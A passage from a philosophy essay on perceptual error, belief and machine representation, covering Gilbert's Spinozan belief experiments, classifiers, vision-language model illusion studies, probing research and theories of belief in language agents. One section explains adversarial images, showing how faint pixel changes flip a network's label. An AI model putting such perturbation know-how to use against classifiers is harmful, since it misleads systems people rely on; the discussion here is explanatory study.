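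A process can also fit a rule of inference without anyone inferring anything. A sieve separates stones as if someone had measured each one and compared it with a limit. The visual system is far more complicated than a sieve, and Bayes's rule may well describe how it combines information. But that does not show that the walker concluded anything, just as it would not show that the farmer's camera had concluded anything if the camera did the same calculation.

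### Understanding and accepting

A perceiver might still have to accept the look of the bush as a separate step, whatever produces that look. Psychologists have tested for such a step, mainly with statements. Descartes held that people first understand an idea and then accept or reject it by an act of will. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea involves accepting it, and that people can reject it only afterwards.

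Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two theories to ways of running a library. In Descartes's library, the librarian reads each new book and tags it red if it is fiction and blue if it is not. In Spinoza's, only fiction gets a tag, so an unread novel looks like a work of fact. Both systems sort the books equally well if the librarian has time to finish. But if someone interrupts the work, Spinoza's librarian will mistake unread novels for fact, while Descartes's will not know what the untagged books are.

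Their first experiment interrupted people in this way. Thirty-five students read definitions of supposed Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The words were nonsense, so the students couldn't judge the definitions themselves. After most definitions, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they were asked which definitions were true.

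In a second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men. The experimenters told them that some were happy and others were only pretending. The word "true" or "false" appeared before or after each face. The interruption was a tone that the women had to classify as high or low. The table gives the percentage of items that people later identified correctly.

| Item | No interruption | Interruption |
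|---|---|---|
| True definition | 55 | 58 |
| False definition | 55 | 35 |
| Sincere smile | 60 | 65 |
| Insincere smile | 65 | 35 |

In both experiments, interruption harmed memory for the false items only, as Spinoza's theory predicts. This happened even when the women knew that a smile was false before they saw it, so the warning apparently did not help them withhold acceptance. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They correctly assessed false sentences about glarks 75.5 per cent of the time if they had speed-read them roughly ten seconds earlier, compared with 83.1 per cent if they had not.

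In a later paper, *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) studied decisions instead of memory. They gave people false information about a criminal defendant and asked them to recommend a sentence. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe the design, participants read robbery reports with true statements in black and false ones in red. In one report the false statements made the crime worse, for example by giving the robber a gun, and in another they made it less serious. Half the participants had a second task, watching for the digit 5 among numbers crossing the screen.

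*Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that people without the second task recommended sentences averaging 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. People busy with the second task recommended an average of 5.83 years when the statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. This suggests that false statements influence people who lack the attention to reject them. It is less clear that the busy people *believed* the statements. Someone who vividly imagines a gun may recommend a harsher sentence while knowing there was no gun, just as someone may check the locks after watching a horror film.

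### Lost information and a lean towards "true"

Suppose interruption simply made people forget which label an item had, and they then tended to guess "true". They would make more mistakes about false items but not about true ones, because their guesses would make up for what they had forgotten. This would produce the same pattern without automatic acceptance.

Gilbert and colleagues checked for this in the experiment with definitions. They included some definitions that the students had never seen. When students mistakenly thought they remembered one of these, they were more likely to call it false (8 per cent of the unseen items) than true (3 per cent). The students also took no longer to answer questions about interrupted items, which suggests that they were no less certain about them. These checks are reasonable, but in the experiment with smiles the researchers included no new faces in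 the test and did not record response times.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion, which psychologists also apply to the Müller-Lyer lines, gives another way to examine the smiles. If *H* is the proportion of sincere smiles that people call true, *F* is the proportion of insincere smiles that they call true, and *z* converts each proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, then

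sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

If every woman answered every question, *H* was 0.60 and *F* was 0.35 without interruption, and both were 0.65 with interruption. Sensitivity therefore fell from about 0.64 to zero, and the criterion moved from 0.07, which is close to neutral, to −0.39, a lean towards "true".

After an interruption, the women as a group could not tell the sincere smiles from the insincere ones, and judged about two-thirds of each kind to be sincere. They may have accepted every smile at first and then failed to reject the insincere ones. Or they may have forgotten the labels and relied on the sensible prior that people who smile are usually happy. The results fit both explanations, and they come from only 18 women, each of whom judged four interrupted faces.

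The interruptions destroyed information about the smiles, but in the experiments Phillips discusses, the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines did not change people's sensitivity to length. A failure to reject false information is therefore a poor model for the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### A failure to replicate, and what it explains

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that the results depended on the choice of statements. If you learn that a twyrin is *not* a doctor, you learn almost nothing, so you can only remember the sentence with a "not" attached. But if you learn that someone does not own a television, you can picture an unusual and perhaps bookish person and remember that picture instead.

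They showed 20 students photographs of people with statements such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", labelled true or false, and interrupted some trials with a tone. When a statement was uninformative if false, interruption made students worse at remembering that it was false, but not that it was true, as in the 1990 study. When a statement was informative if false, interruption did not have this effect. So distraction does not always impair people's memory that a statement is false, contrary to what the simplest version of Spinoza's theory predicts.

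This explains the results for the Hopi definitions well. It fits the smiles less well, because the women had heard that the insincere men were sad, which made an insincere smile informative. For the smiles, forgetting combined with a bias towards "true" seems a better alternative to Spinoza's theory.

Hasson and colleagues also tested whether people treat a statement as true before they know whether it is. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and, after each one, had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised related words such as "optimist" in an average of 626 milliseconds after a statement labelled true, 721 after one labelled false, and 698 if no label had appeared yet. If understanding a statement meant accepting it, the students should have responded as quickly after unlabelled statements as after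 true ones, but they were slower. A follower of Spinoza could say that the students accepted each statement briefly and then stopped, since they had four seconds and knew that a label was coming. But if acceptance can disappear that quickly without any reason to reject the statement, it is not much like belief.

People may also be more likely to accept statements from some sources than from others. Bergstrom (2012) tested in four experiments whether people favour information from someone close to them, such as a best friend, and found partial support for the idea. According to the philosopher Justin Steinberg, psychologists and philosophers have disputed the merits of the Spinozan theory for several decades.

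### From statements to seeing

These experiments show little about whether seeing involves acceptance, because participants had to remember whether someone else had called an item true. Even the women who looked at smiles did not have to decide what they saw, since nobody doubted that the men were smiling.

Gilbert and colleagues argue from perception to language. They take it as fairly obvious that people believe what they see first and question it later, as when a driver swerves to avoid a dachshund in the road. They quote Thomas Reid's remark that belief "is included in the very nature of the perception". They then suggest that understanding a sentence may work the same way, perhaps because the ability to understand speech evolved from perception. Using their conclusion about sentences to support the claim about seeing would be circular, because their argument already assumes that claim.

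Their reason for the premise is that an animal that analysed everything it saw before acting would not survive long. This is close to Byrne's argument that simple animals have no use for a separate step of acceptance. It makes it likely that animals *act* on appearances immediately. But a driver might also swerve because of a rule that it is better to swerve for a shadow than to hit a dog, and following that rule would require only a low threshold for swerving.

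Rejection also has different results for sentences and illusions. When someone learns that a twyrin is not a doctor, the claim that it is one stops seeming true. But even if Spinoza was right about how people come to believe things, the Müller-Lyer lines can still look unequal after a viewer stops accepting that they are. This would not be so if Byrne is right that the informed viewer goes on believing the lines are unequal.

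A more direct experiment would distract people who know that the lines are equal and ask them to bet quickly on which is longer. Spinoza's theory predicts that they would bet on the longer-looking line more often than people who aren't distracted. Descartes's theory predicts no such tendency if people withhold acceptance until they have time to think. The experimenters would need to check that the distraction hadn't made people forget the measurement.

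The persistence of illusions and the flipping cube support the view that perception is active in the sense of *constructive processing*, since the visual system arrives at one interpretation of an ambiguous image whatever the perceiver believes. None of the evidence supports the idea that perception is active because perceivers *choose* to accept what they see. Marsh and Yang describe disbelief in Gilbert's theory as "an active second step", so the effort lies in rejecting a claim. The experiments of Hasson and colleagues suggest that even withholding belief may take little effort.

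## Whether a machine's perceptual errors are its own

A visual system that settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous image will sometimes settle on the wrong one, whether the system belongs to a person or a machine. Richard Gregory argued this in his 1967 paper "Will Seeing Machines Have Illusions?". Unlike a camera, which only has to record an image, a seeing machine has to work out which objects produced it. Because images are ambiguous, the machine must rely on assumptions about what the world is usually like. Gregory expected those assumptions to cause characteristic errors whenever they failed.

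He attributes the Müller-Lyer illusion to the mistaken assumption that the fins are signs of distance. Holt's cameras did not output a length for each line, but a device that did could make the same assumption. If it registered a line with outward fins as 10 per cent farther away than it is, it would report a 5 cm line as 5.5 cm long. The report would be false if it were about the line's length. But an engineer built the device to measure lines, and perhaps the report is about length only because people interpret it that way.

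### One picture through a classifier

Suppose the farmer's camera sends its picture of the bush at dusk to a classifier, which sorts pictures into cows, bushes and boulders. The classifier is a neural network, a program made up of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or *weights*. It processes the picture in four stages:

1. *Pixel values.* The picture arrives as a grid of numbers. If the grid is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values for each pixel, there are 150,528 numbers. Those in the middle of the bush are near 30, on a scale from 0 to 255.
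2. *Learned features.* Each unit in the first layer multiplies a small patch of pixel values by its weights and adds up the results. One unit may output a high number wherever a dark area meets a lighter one. Later layers combine these outputs, and a unit deep in the network may output a high number for dark, rounded shapes above grass.
3. *Scores.* The last layer outputs a score for each category, say 2.1 for "cow", 1.4 for "bush" and 0.2 for "boulder". The network turns these into proportions by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09.
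4. *Label.* A final line of code picks the largest proportion and prints "cow".

The pixel values are not false about the bush. A faulty sensor might output 90 where it should output 30, but the maker who calibrated it set that standard.

The features are harder to assess. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network gave her a low credit score. She points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number indicates about her. The bank replies that it means nothing on its own. Nobody decided beforehand what any unit in the farmer's classifier should detect, either. As with the frog and the pellet, this makes error hard to establish, since a unit's high output for the bush was wrong if an engineer later calls the unit a cow detector, but right if she calls it a detector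 of dark, rounded shapes.

The figure of 0.61, like the walker's 0.56, is not false merely because the thing is a bush. The label "cow" is more plausibly false, but this depends on the standard we use. It is false by the designer's standard, because the designer meant "cow" to apply to cattle. It may be correct by the standard of the labelled data, because people labelled the training pictures, and someone who saw only this dusk picture might also have written "cow". It is wrong for the farmer, who wants to bring the cattle in. But if a robot mower uses the label only to decide what to steer round, the label is good enough, because the mower should steer round a bush too.

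The same standards conflict in a different way over a bull. The designer and the labellers might accept "cow" for it, and the mower should avoid it, but a farmer counting animals to milk will count one too many. When engineers quote a classifier's error rate, they normally mean how often its output differs from the labels in the data, which a program can count.

### Networks that are fooled, and pictures made to fool them

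Gregory's prediction has partly come true. Watanabe (2026) notes in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* that networks trained for prediction reproduced illusory motion in his 2018 experiment, and that a 2019 study found illusions could deceive convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. These networks had learned from images alone, so they could not have been repeating what people write about illusions.

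Networks also make errors that people never make. An *adversarial image* is a picture that someone has altered slightly to change a network's output. Cappelen and Dever mention bits of coloured tape on an object, a small change of camera angle, and pixel changes too faint to see. In a well-known example from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

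Such a small change can probably have such a large effect because many tiny shifts in pixel values add up. The farmer's classifier scored "cow" 0.7 higher than "bush". Suppose this difference were a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, with each weight either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Shifting one pixel value by 1 would change the difference by only 0.0001, but shifting all of them by 1, each in whichever direction favours "bush", would change it by about 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing it by about 0.04. A real network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one for the explanation to hold.

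Cappelen and Dever point out that when we say the network mistook a panda for a gibbon, we take for granted what it was detecting. They imagine a device trained to blink at photographs of stop signs. It may really detect a complicated pattern of pixels, S, which most of the stop signs in its training pictures happened to have. If so, when an altered photograph of a stop sign lacks S and the device doesn't blink, it has responded correctly to the absence of S. Two networks trained on the same pictures may even detect different patterns.

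If we read the device's output as being about S, the device can never be wrong, because whatever makes it blink counts as having S. The crude causal theory of content has the same drawback. This gives anyone who wants to explain errors a good reason to look for another reading, but it does not show that another reading is true of the device.

### Familiar figures in altered pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are harder to test for illusions because their training text describes the famous ones. A model may output "the top line looks longer" because of how it processed the lines, or because it recognised the figure and reproduced what people usually write about it.

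In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tried to separate these causes with pictures that resemble illusions but contain none, such as Müller-Lyer arrows whose shafts differ greatly in length. He tested eight models on variants of ten illusions. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the illusion-free pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with the words "In the following visual illusion".

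Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found similar errors with everyday subjects. The five models they tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about ordinary pictures of things such as animals, logos and flags. The researchers then altered the pictures, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05 per cent, and about three-quarters of the answers would have been right for the familiar version. Blanking out the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the familiar setting had been prompting the usual answer.

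*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of 15 models on 27 illusions. The items to be compared were the same in the original figures and visibly different in the altered ones. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?". GPT-5 scored 91.72 per cent on the originals and 4.45 per cent on the altered figures. When the researchers removed the elements that cause the illusion, such as the fins, it scored 96.55 per cent on the originals and 52.24 per cent on the altered figures. The first drop is 1.97 times the second, and the researchers take a ratio above 1 as a sign that the model is relying on memory over the picture.

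Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures involving size by 64 points, and they infer that it had been able to see the differences. But its accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points. A model that had switched from answering "same" to answering "different" would show much the same pattern, so the inference is weak. Memory also doesn't explain every model's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered figures than on the originals, and the researchers attribute the errors of several Qwen models to poor visual processing.

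In October 2026, Watanabe tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new pictures he had drawn based on 25 illusions. In some he reversed the elements that cause the illusion, so that the other line should look longer, and in others he removed them. When he asked which line was *actually* longer, or a similar question, the models gave the illusory answer between 0.4 and 13 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on whether it could reason before answering. When he told them that the lines were equal and asked which one *looked* longer, they gave the illusory answer between 71 and 89 per cent of the time.

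When Sonnet could reason first and its answer named a side, it named the illusory side in 85 per cent of cases. The illusory side changed when Watanabe reversed the fins, so a preference for answering "top" does not explain this. But recognition explains some of the answers. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90 per cent of the time.

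The models also detected real differences of 10 per cent between lines, discs and the like, but Watanabe tested this only in pictures without fins or other misleading elements. His results therefore don't show whether these models would repeat GPT-5's error on altered illusions.

The model's answer that one of two equal lines looks longer is true if it is about how the lines look to people, but if it is about how they look to the model, it is true only if things look some way to the model. Watanabe says his data cannot distinguish a human-like effect from learned descriptions of one. The answer about the triangle is more clearly an error, at least if the question is about what people would see.

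### Visual encoding or the answer given

Changing a model's accuracy does not always reveal why it went wrong. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 90.48 per cent accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of 630 pictures. They processed the pictures to weaken misleading surroundings, rewrote the prompts and took a majority vote over five answers. Because they made these changes together, we cannot tell from the score whether the original difficulty lay in vision or in memory.

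Other researchers look inside the models with a *probe*, a small classifier used to recover some fact about the picture from a model's internal activity. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana and asked what colour the object was. Some answered "yellow". In most of the models, the internal activity distinguished the blue banana from a normal one about as strongly when the answer was "yellow" as when it was "blue". The answer depended much more on how far "blue" outscored "yellow" in the model's last layer.

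The same researchers then replaced a model's activity for the blue banana with its activity for a normal one. This changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers from the colour shown to the usual colour, so the models were using that activity to produce their answers. In these cases the model had encoded the picture's colour, and the error arose when it selected between that colour and the usual colour of bananas.

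*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such errors are, using more than 6,000 pictures and questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. For example, a model might answer "green" when a traffic light was red. The information needed for the right answer was present in an estimated 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, or at least 77.5 and 61.0 per cent after allowing for mistakes by the probe. Both models are small and date from before 2026, so the percentages may not apply to today's best models. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for the slant of textured surfaces. A probe recovered slant relative to the line of sight almost perfectly, although the models could not report slant reliably.

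A probe can also recover information that a model doesn't use. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a squiggle and asked which of four squiggles in a second picture matched it. The model chose correctly 41 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, while a probe at the point where the model produces its answer was right 64 per cent of the time. Removing or amplifying the part of the activity that the probe was reading changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In a harder task, matching corresponding points on different objects in real photographs, the information was present in the model's encoding of the pictures but did not reach the point where it produces its answer.

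These findings matter to the function view, on which a representation must do more than carry information. The activity that distinguished the blue banana more plausibly represents blue, since replacing it changed the answer. That error resembles seeing a blue banana and absent-mindedly calling it yellow. With Zhang's squiggles, we have less reason to say that the model had seen the match and failed to report it.

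Models also tend to give an answer when the picture does not settle the question. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports that when a question could refer to more than one thing in a picture, models committed to a single answer in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. When the models had to list the candidates first, four of the five still committed to a single answer in 48.9 to 85.0 per cent of cases. This error again lies in the answer, because a model that has listed two cars has enough information to ask which one the user means.

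### Meaning for the farmer and meaning for the machine

Researchers who say that a model encodes "blue" are already treating its activity as being about colour. John Searle's 1980 *Chinese room* argument challenges such descriptions. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for responding to Chinese characters with other characters. People outside may think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle holds that a computer running a program understands no more than this person does.

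A clerk in a shed could run the farmer's classifier in the same way. She receives 150,528 numbers, multiplies and adds them as a rulebook directs, and passes out a slip with a mark that the farmer reads as "cow". The slip is wrong about the bush, but the clerk has made no mistake. She did the sums correctly and doesn't know that the numbers came from a picture. One reply is that the error belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, and so contain the whole system, and still understand nothing.

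His argument is about understanding, however, and misrepresentation may require less. A frog's visual system can misrepresent a pellet without the frog understanding anything. Similarly, a clerk who has memorised the rulebook might contain a state that is false about the bush without being mistaken herself, just as the visual system of a viewer who knows the Müller-Lyer lines are equal may still represent them as unequal. But something would have to make the clerk's state represent cows, and following the rules does not seem to be enough.

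Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, asks whether a machine's states represent anything for the machine itself. His examples include the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree outside an Australian club. A sign explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only for people who use it that way. Müller argues that the metal strip inside a thermostat likewise has its function only because of how people use it, as does a column of mercury, which can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge.

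He thinks that the symbols of ordinary AI programs are no different. A number in memory may stand for a place in a room, but only for the programmers. A program has a "plan" only in the sense that we call one of its states a plan. By this reasoning, the label "cow" was an error only for the farmer, because it had no meaning for the classifier. If a neighbour bought the camera and used it to find overgrown bushes at dusk, the same output would be a success.

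Müller also doubts that evolution gives brain states functions of their own, because an evolutionary function may be only one among many. He leaves the question open, but if natural functions do not exist, the frog's state is no more about food than the classifier's is about cows, and the walker's visual system misrepresented nothing either. Müller is willing to consider something like this, since he thinks that intelligent behaviour may not need representations. Anyone who is confident that the walker's visual system can be wrong, and who explains this by its function, needs a reason why training could not give a machine functions too.

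Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for meaning in a network's calculations, because we do not find it by examining people's brains either. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and a speaker at the far end of the chain can use it to refer to that person without being able to describe them. Something outside the speaker's head fixes the reference. A network takes no part in naming things and does not intend to use a word as others do, so Cappelen and Dever propose that training fixes the reference of its outputs instead. People label examples, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. In the farmer's case, this would make the output "cow" refer to cows, and the neighbour's new use for the camera would not by itself change what the output meant.

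A state's content can originate with other people without depending on anyone's interpretation now. A child learns the word "cow" from other people, and we don't conclude that the child's mistakes about cows belong to the parents. So a critic can't show that a network's intentionality is derived just by pointing out that its labels got their meaning from the people who wrote them.

Another objection concerns how Cappelen and Dever choose between theories of content. They recommend the theory that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. If our interest in knowledge determines what a network's outputs are about, it is hard to call their content original. Cappelen and Dever could answer that our interests only guide the choice of a theory, which then points to existing facts about training. This answer works if those facts favour one content over others. If they fit several contents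 equally well, our interests determine which one we choose, as the engineer's did when she called a unit a cow detector. Cappelen and Dever say they have not refuted the view that all talk of machine content is loose talk.

### What training selects for

On historical theories, an organ gets its function from its history, and training gives a network a somewhat similar history. A connection in the classifier has its present weight because adjustments in that direction reduced the network's errors during training. The network did not reproduce, but neither do the connections in an animal's brain, and many supporters of the function view accept that learning creates functions.

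Success differs for frogs and networks, however. A frog that catches only pellets goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a network trained on labelled examples succeeds by matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high credit risks. Was the network trained to detect high risk, or *high risk or being A, B or C*? Suppose Pat also labels three bushes at dusk as cows. If the network's function comes from what the pictures labelled "cow" actually had in common, the disjunction problem returns. If it comes from what Pat meant by the label, the function is to detect cows, but it depends on Pat's intentions.

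The usual scoring methods also reward a network for outputting proportions rather than labels. One of them, the *Brier score*, is the squared distance between the network's output and the ideal number (1 for a cow, 0 for anything else), averaged over all the pictures, so a lower score is better. Suppose that 61 of every 100 training pictures resembling the one of the bush have the label "cow". A network that outputs 0.61 for all of them will average about 0.24, and one that outputs 1 will average 0.39. Training therefore favours the network that outputs 0.61. On a theory that takes functions from training, the trained part of the classifier performed its function when it gave the bush 0.61. The false label came from the untrained final step, which a programmer wrote.

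Some training does not need labels. When a network learns to predict the next frame of a video, training compares its prediction with the frame that follows. If the network predicts movement in a still picture, the comparison will show an error without anyone having to check. This is closer to the frog's situation, because the standard comes from what happens rather than from a label someone wrote.

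A function can belong to a system even if someone else's purposes explain how it got there. A breeder chooses which hounds to breed, but if a hound bred for its sense of smell follows a false trail, the mistake is the hound's. Likewise, the fact that a person chose prediction as the network's goal doesn't by itself mean that the network's errors aren't its own. But the hound uses its nose to find things, while a classifier that only prints labels does nothing with them.

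### A mower that corrects itself

Suppose the farmer's robot mower uses the classifier's labels to steer. It keeps five metres away from cows, which may get up and move, but it cuts the grass right up to a bush. The classifier labels the bush by the hedge "cow", so the mower leaves a half-circle of about 39 square metres uncut. One evening a wheel slips, and the mower's bumper touches the bush and registers something springy and fixed to the ground. The mower changes the label to "bush" and adjusts its weights. The next evening it mows up to the hedge.

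The machine's own steering now uses the label, which makes the steering a consumer of the label in Millikan's terms. It leaves the right amount of grass only if the label matches what is there. The correction also came from contact with the bush rather than from a person's opinion of a picture. Searle considered robots too, and replied that the person in the room could receive numbers from a camera and send out others to drive motors without knowing what any of them did. That is true of the person, but it again concerns understanding rather than whether the label can be wrong.

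Müller's objection to the roboticist Rodney Brooks is more relevant. Around 1990, Brooks built robots out of simple layers with no central model of the world. In one, called Allen, one layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third made it explore distant places. Brooks thought goal-directed behaviour emerged from the interaction of such parts. Müller replies that the builders designed the behaviour and kept adjusting the machines until they got what they wanted.

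The same applies to the mower if a programmer decided that the bumper should overrule the camera. If a cow is lying behind a springy branch, the mower may touch the branch and change a true label to a false one, by the same process that corrected its label for the bush. So we can't call the mower's revisions corrections without a reason to say that the process is *for* making the labels fit the world.

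Learning could supply part of that reason. Suppose the mower began with no rule about which sensor to trust, and came to rely on the bumper because labels based on contact led to fewer collisions and less uncut grass. The process would then have a history of success that did not depend on anyone checking the labels. Someone chose to reward the mower for cutting grass, as the breeder chose to reward scent, but no one supplied the label for what was by the hedge.

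Suppose that the farmer moves away and the mower, which charges itself from a solar panel, keeps working with nobody reading its labels. If the label "cow" represented things only for the farmer, it can no longer be false. But on a function view that allows for learning, when the mower labels a new bush "cow" and leaves a half-circle uncut, the label misrepresents the bush much as a frog's visual state misrepresents an experimenter's hand.

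Uncut grass does not harm the mower, but a frog that snaps at the wrong things may starve. Cappelen and Dever list three places where a machine's purposes might come from: the designers' intentions, whatever in the machine corresponds to survival, or the combined system of machine and people. The designer wanted the grass cut, so the label was wrong by the standard of the designers' intentions. The combined system gives the same result while the farmer is there to enjoy the lawn, but that system no longer exists once the farmer is gone. By the standard of survival, leaving some grass uncut is not a failure, and perhaps the mower was not wrong at all. The mower would be more like the frog if needless detours drained its battery before it could get back into the sun.

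## Whether machines judge, assert and believe

A mower that steers round a bush because it has labelled the bush "cow" may misrepresent the bush, but it does nothing else with the label. The walker who took the bush for a cow could also have told the farmer, wondered why the rest of the herd had gone, and later admitted his mistake. Beliefs normally affect how people talk, reason and act, so a state that lacks this range of effects could represent a cow by the hedge without being a belief that one is there.

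Suppose a farmer installs a *language agent*, a program that uses a language model to observe, remember and plan. Each evening the agent receives a picture from the camera, writes a sentence about it in a memory file and plans the mower's route. At dusk one evening it writes "There is a cow by the hedge", routes the mower around the spot and texts the farmer that a cow is still out. The thing by the hedge is a bush, so what the agent wrote is false. Whether it has also formed a false belief or made a false assertion depends on what believing and asserting require.

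### What theories of belief require

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many leading theories of belief imply that language agents have beliefs. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. A program records each agent's observations in a file. A language model then picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and plans the next day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked them what they would like to do there and used their answers in its plans.

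*Dispositional* theories define belief by what it makes someone ready to do. In Robert Stalnaker's version, you believe something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. The mower's detour is weak evidence of such a belief, since the same readiness to act can fit several beliefs equally well. The evidence would be stronger if several things changed together, for example if deleting the entry about the cow made the agent both send the mower straight on and lower its count of animals to feed.

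*Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent with those beliefs. Dennett adds that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This rules out a thermostat, which behaves as if it thought the room was cold, because the metal strip inside it explains everything it does. The party planner's many conversations, by contrast, have little in common except the party.

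*Representationalists* say a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Jerry Fodor: the state must be able to be true or false, it must cause things, and common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of it. They think the sentences in a language agent's memory meet all three. One could object that these sentences are true or false only because English speakers gave the words their meanings. A farmer's diary also contains sentences that affect what happens the next day, and nobody thinks the diary believes them. But children also get the meanings of their words from other people. The agent also differs from the diary because it writes the entries and acts on them itself, while the diary needs a reader.

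Some philosophers also require *consciousness* for belief. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, so a system that acts and reasons correctly but experiences nothing would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if advanced aliens visited, we could know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. Someone who ties belief to experience could say that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious. No behaviour clearly shows that a language model meets this requirement, because it can describe experiences by drawing on what people have written about theirs.

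The same theories tend to imply that language agents have desires as well as beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents may have wellbeing, since on one popular theory someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

### One number behind many answers

If a system has beliefs in the sense that dispositionalists and interpretationists intend, some of its answers should help us predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on models ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three tasks: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, working out whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, they asked the models for three probability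 estimates in different formats and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

They then asked whether a single number, *z*, could account for all 16 outputs. They interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = *α* + *β* × (log-odds of *z*),

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each decision. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of *z* equals −*α*/*β*. A larger *β* makes the switch sharper. For example, if a model switches at 20 per cent and its *z* is 25 per cent, it will act 57 per cent of the time when *β* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when *β* is 10. Smolin and Wilder found only a weak, noisy relationship in the less capable models, while the strong ones came closer to acting whenever *z* passed a threshold.

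The researchers hid the decisions and predicted them from the probability estimates, then hid the estimates and predicted them from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. For the best models, asking once for a numerical probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power.

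Smolin and Wilder also worded equivalent choices differently. They might tell a model to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, tell it that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that won 4 points if the event occurred and lost 1 point if it did not. Anyone who puts the probability at 25 per cent and cares only about the average result should act in all three versions. Weaker models often needed more confidence before they would take the bet. The strongest model showed little sign of this.

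These results are good evidence that something in the strong models keeps their answers and decisions consistent with each other. But the number might reflect what a well-informed person would think rather than what the model itself takes to be true. An actor who has studied a doctor's opinions could also answer 16 questions about a patient consistently. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

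Other evidence comes from experiments on models' internal activity. A state that works as a belief should be accurate fairly often, fit with the system's other states and affect what the system does. The activity for the blue banana that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied affected what the model did, but the activity that Zhang's probe read did not. These studies did not test whether the states they located fit together across many decisions. Smolin and Wilder tested for that, but they did not locate a state inside the models.

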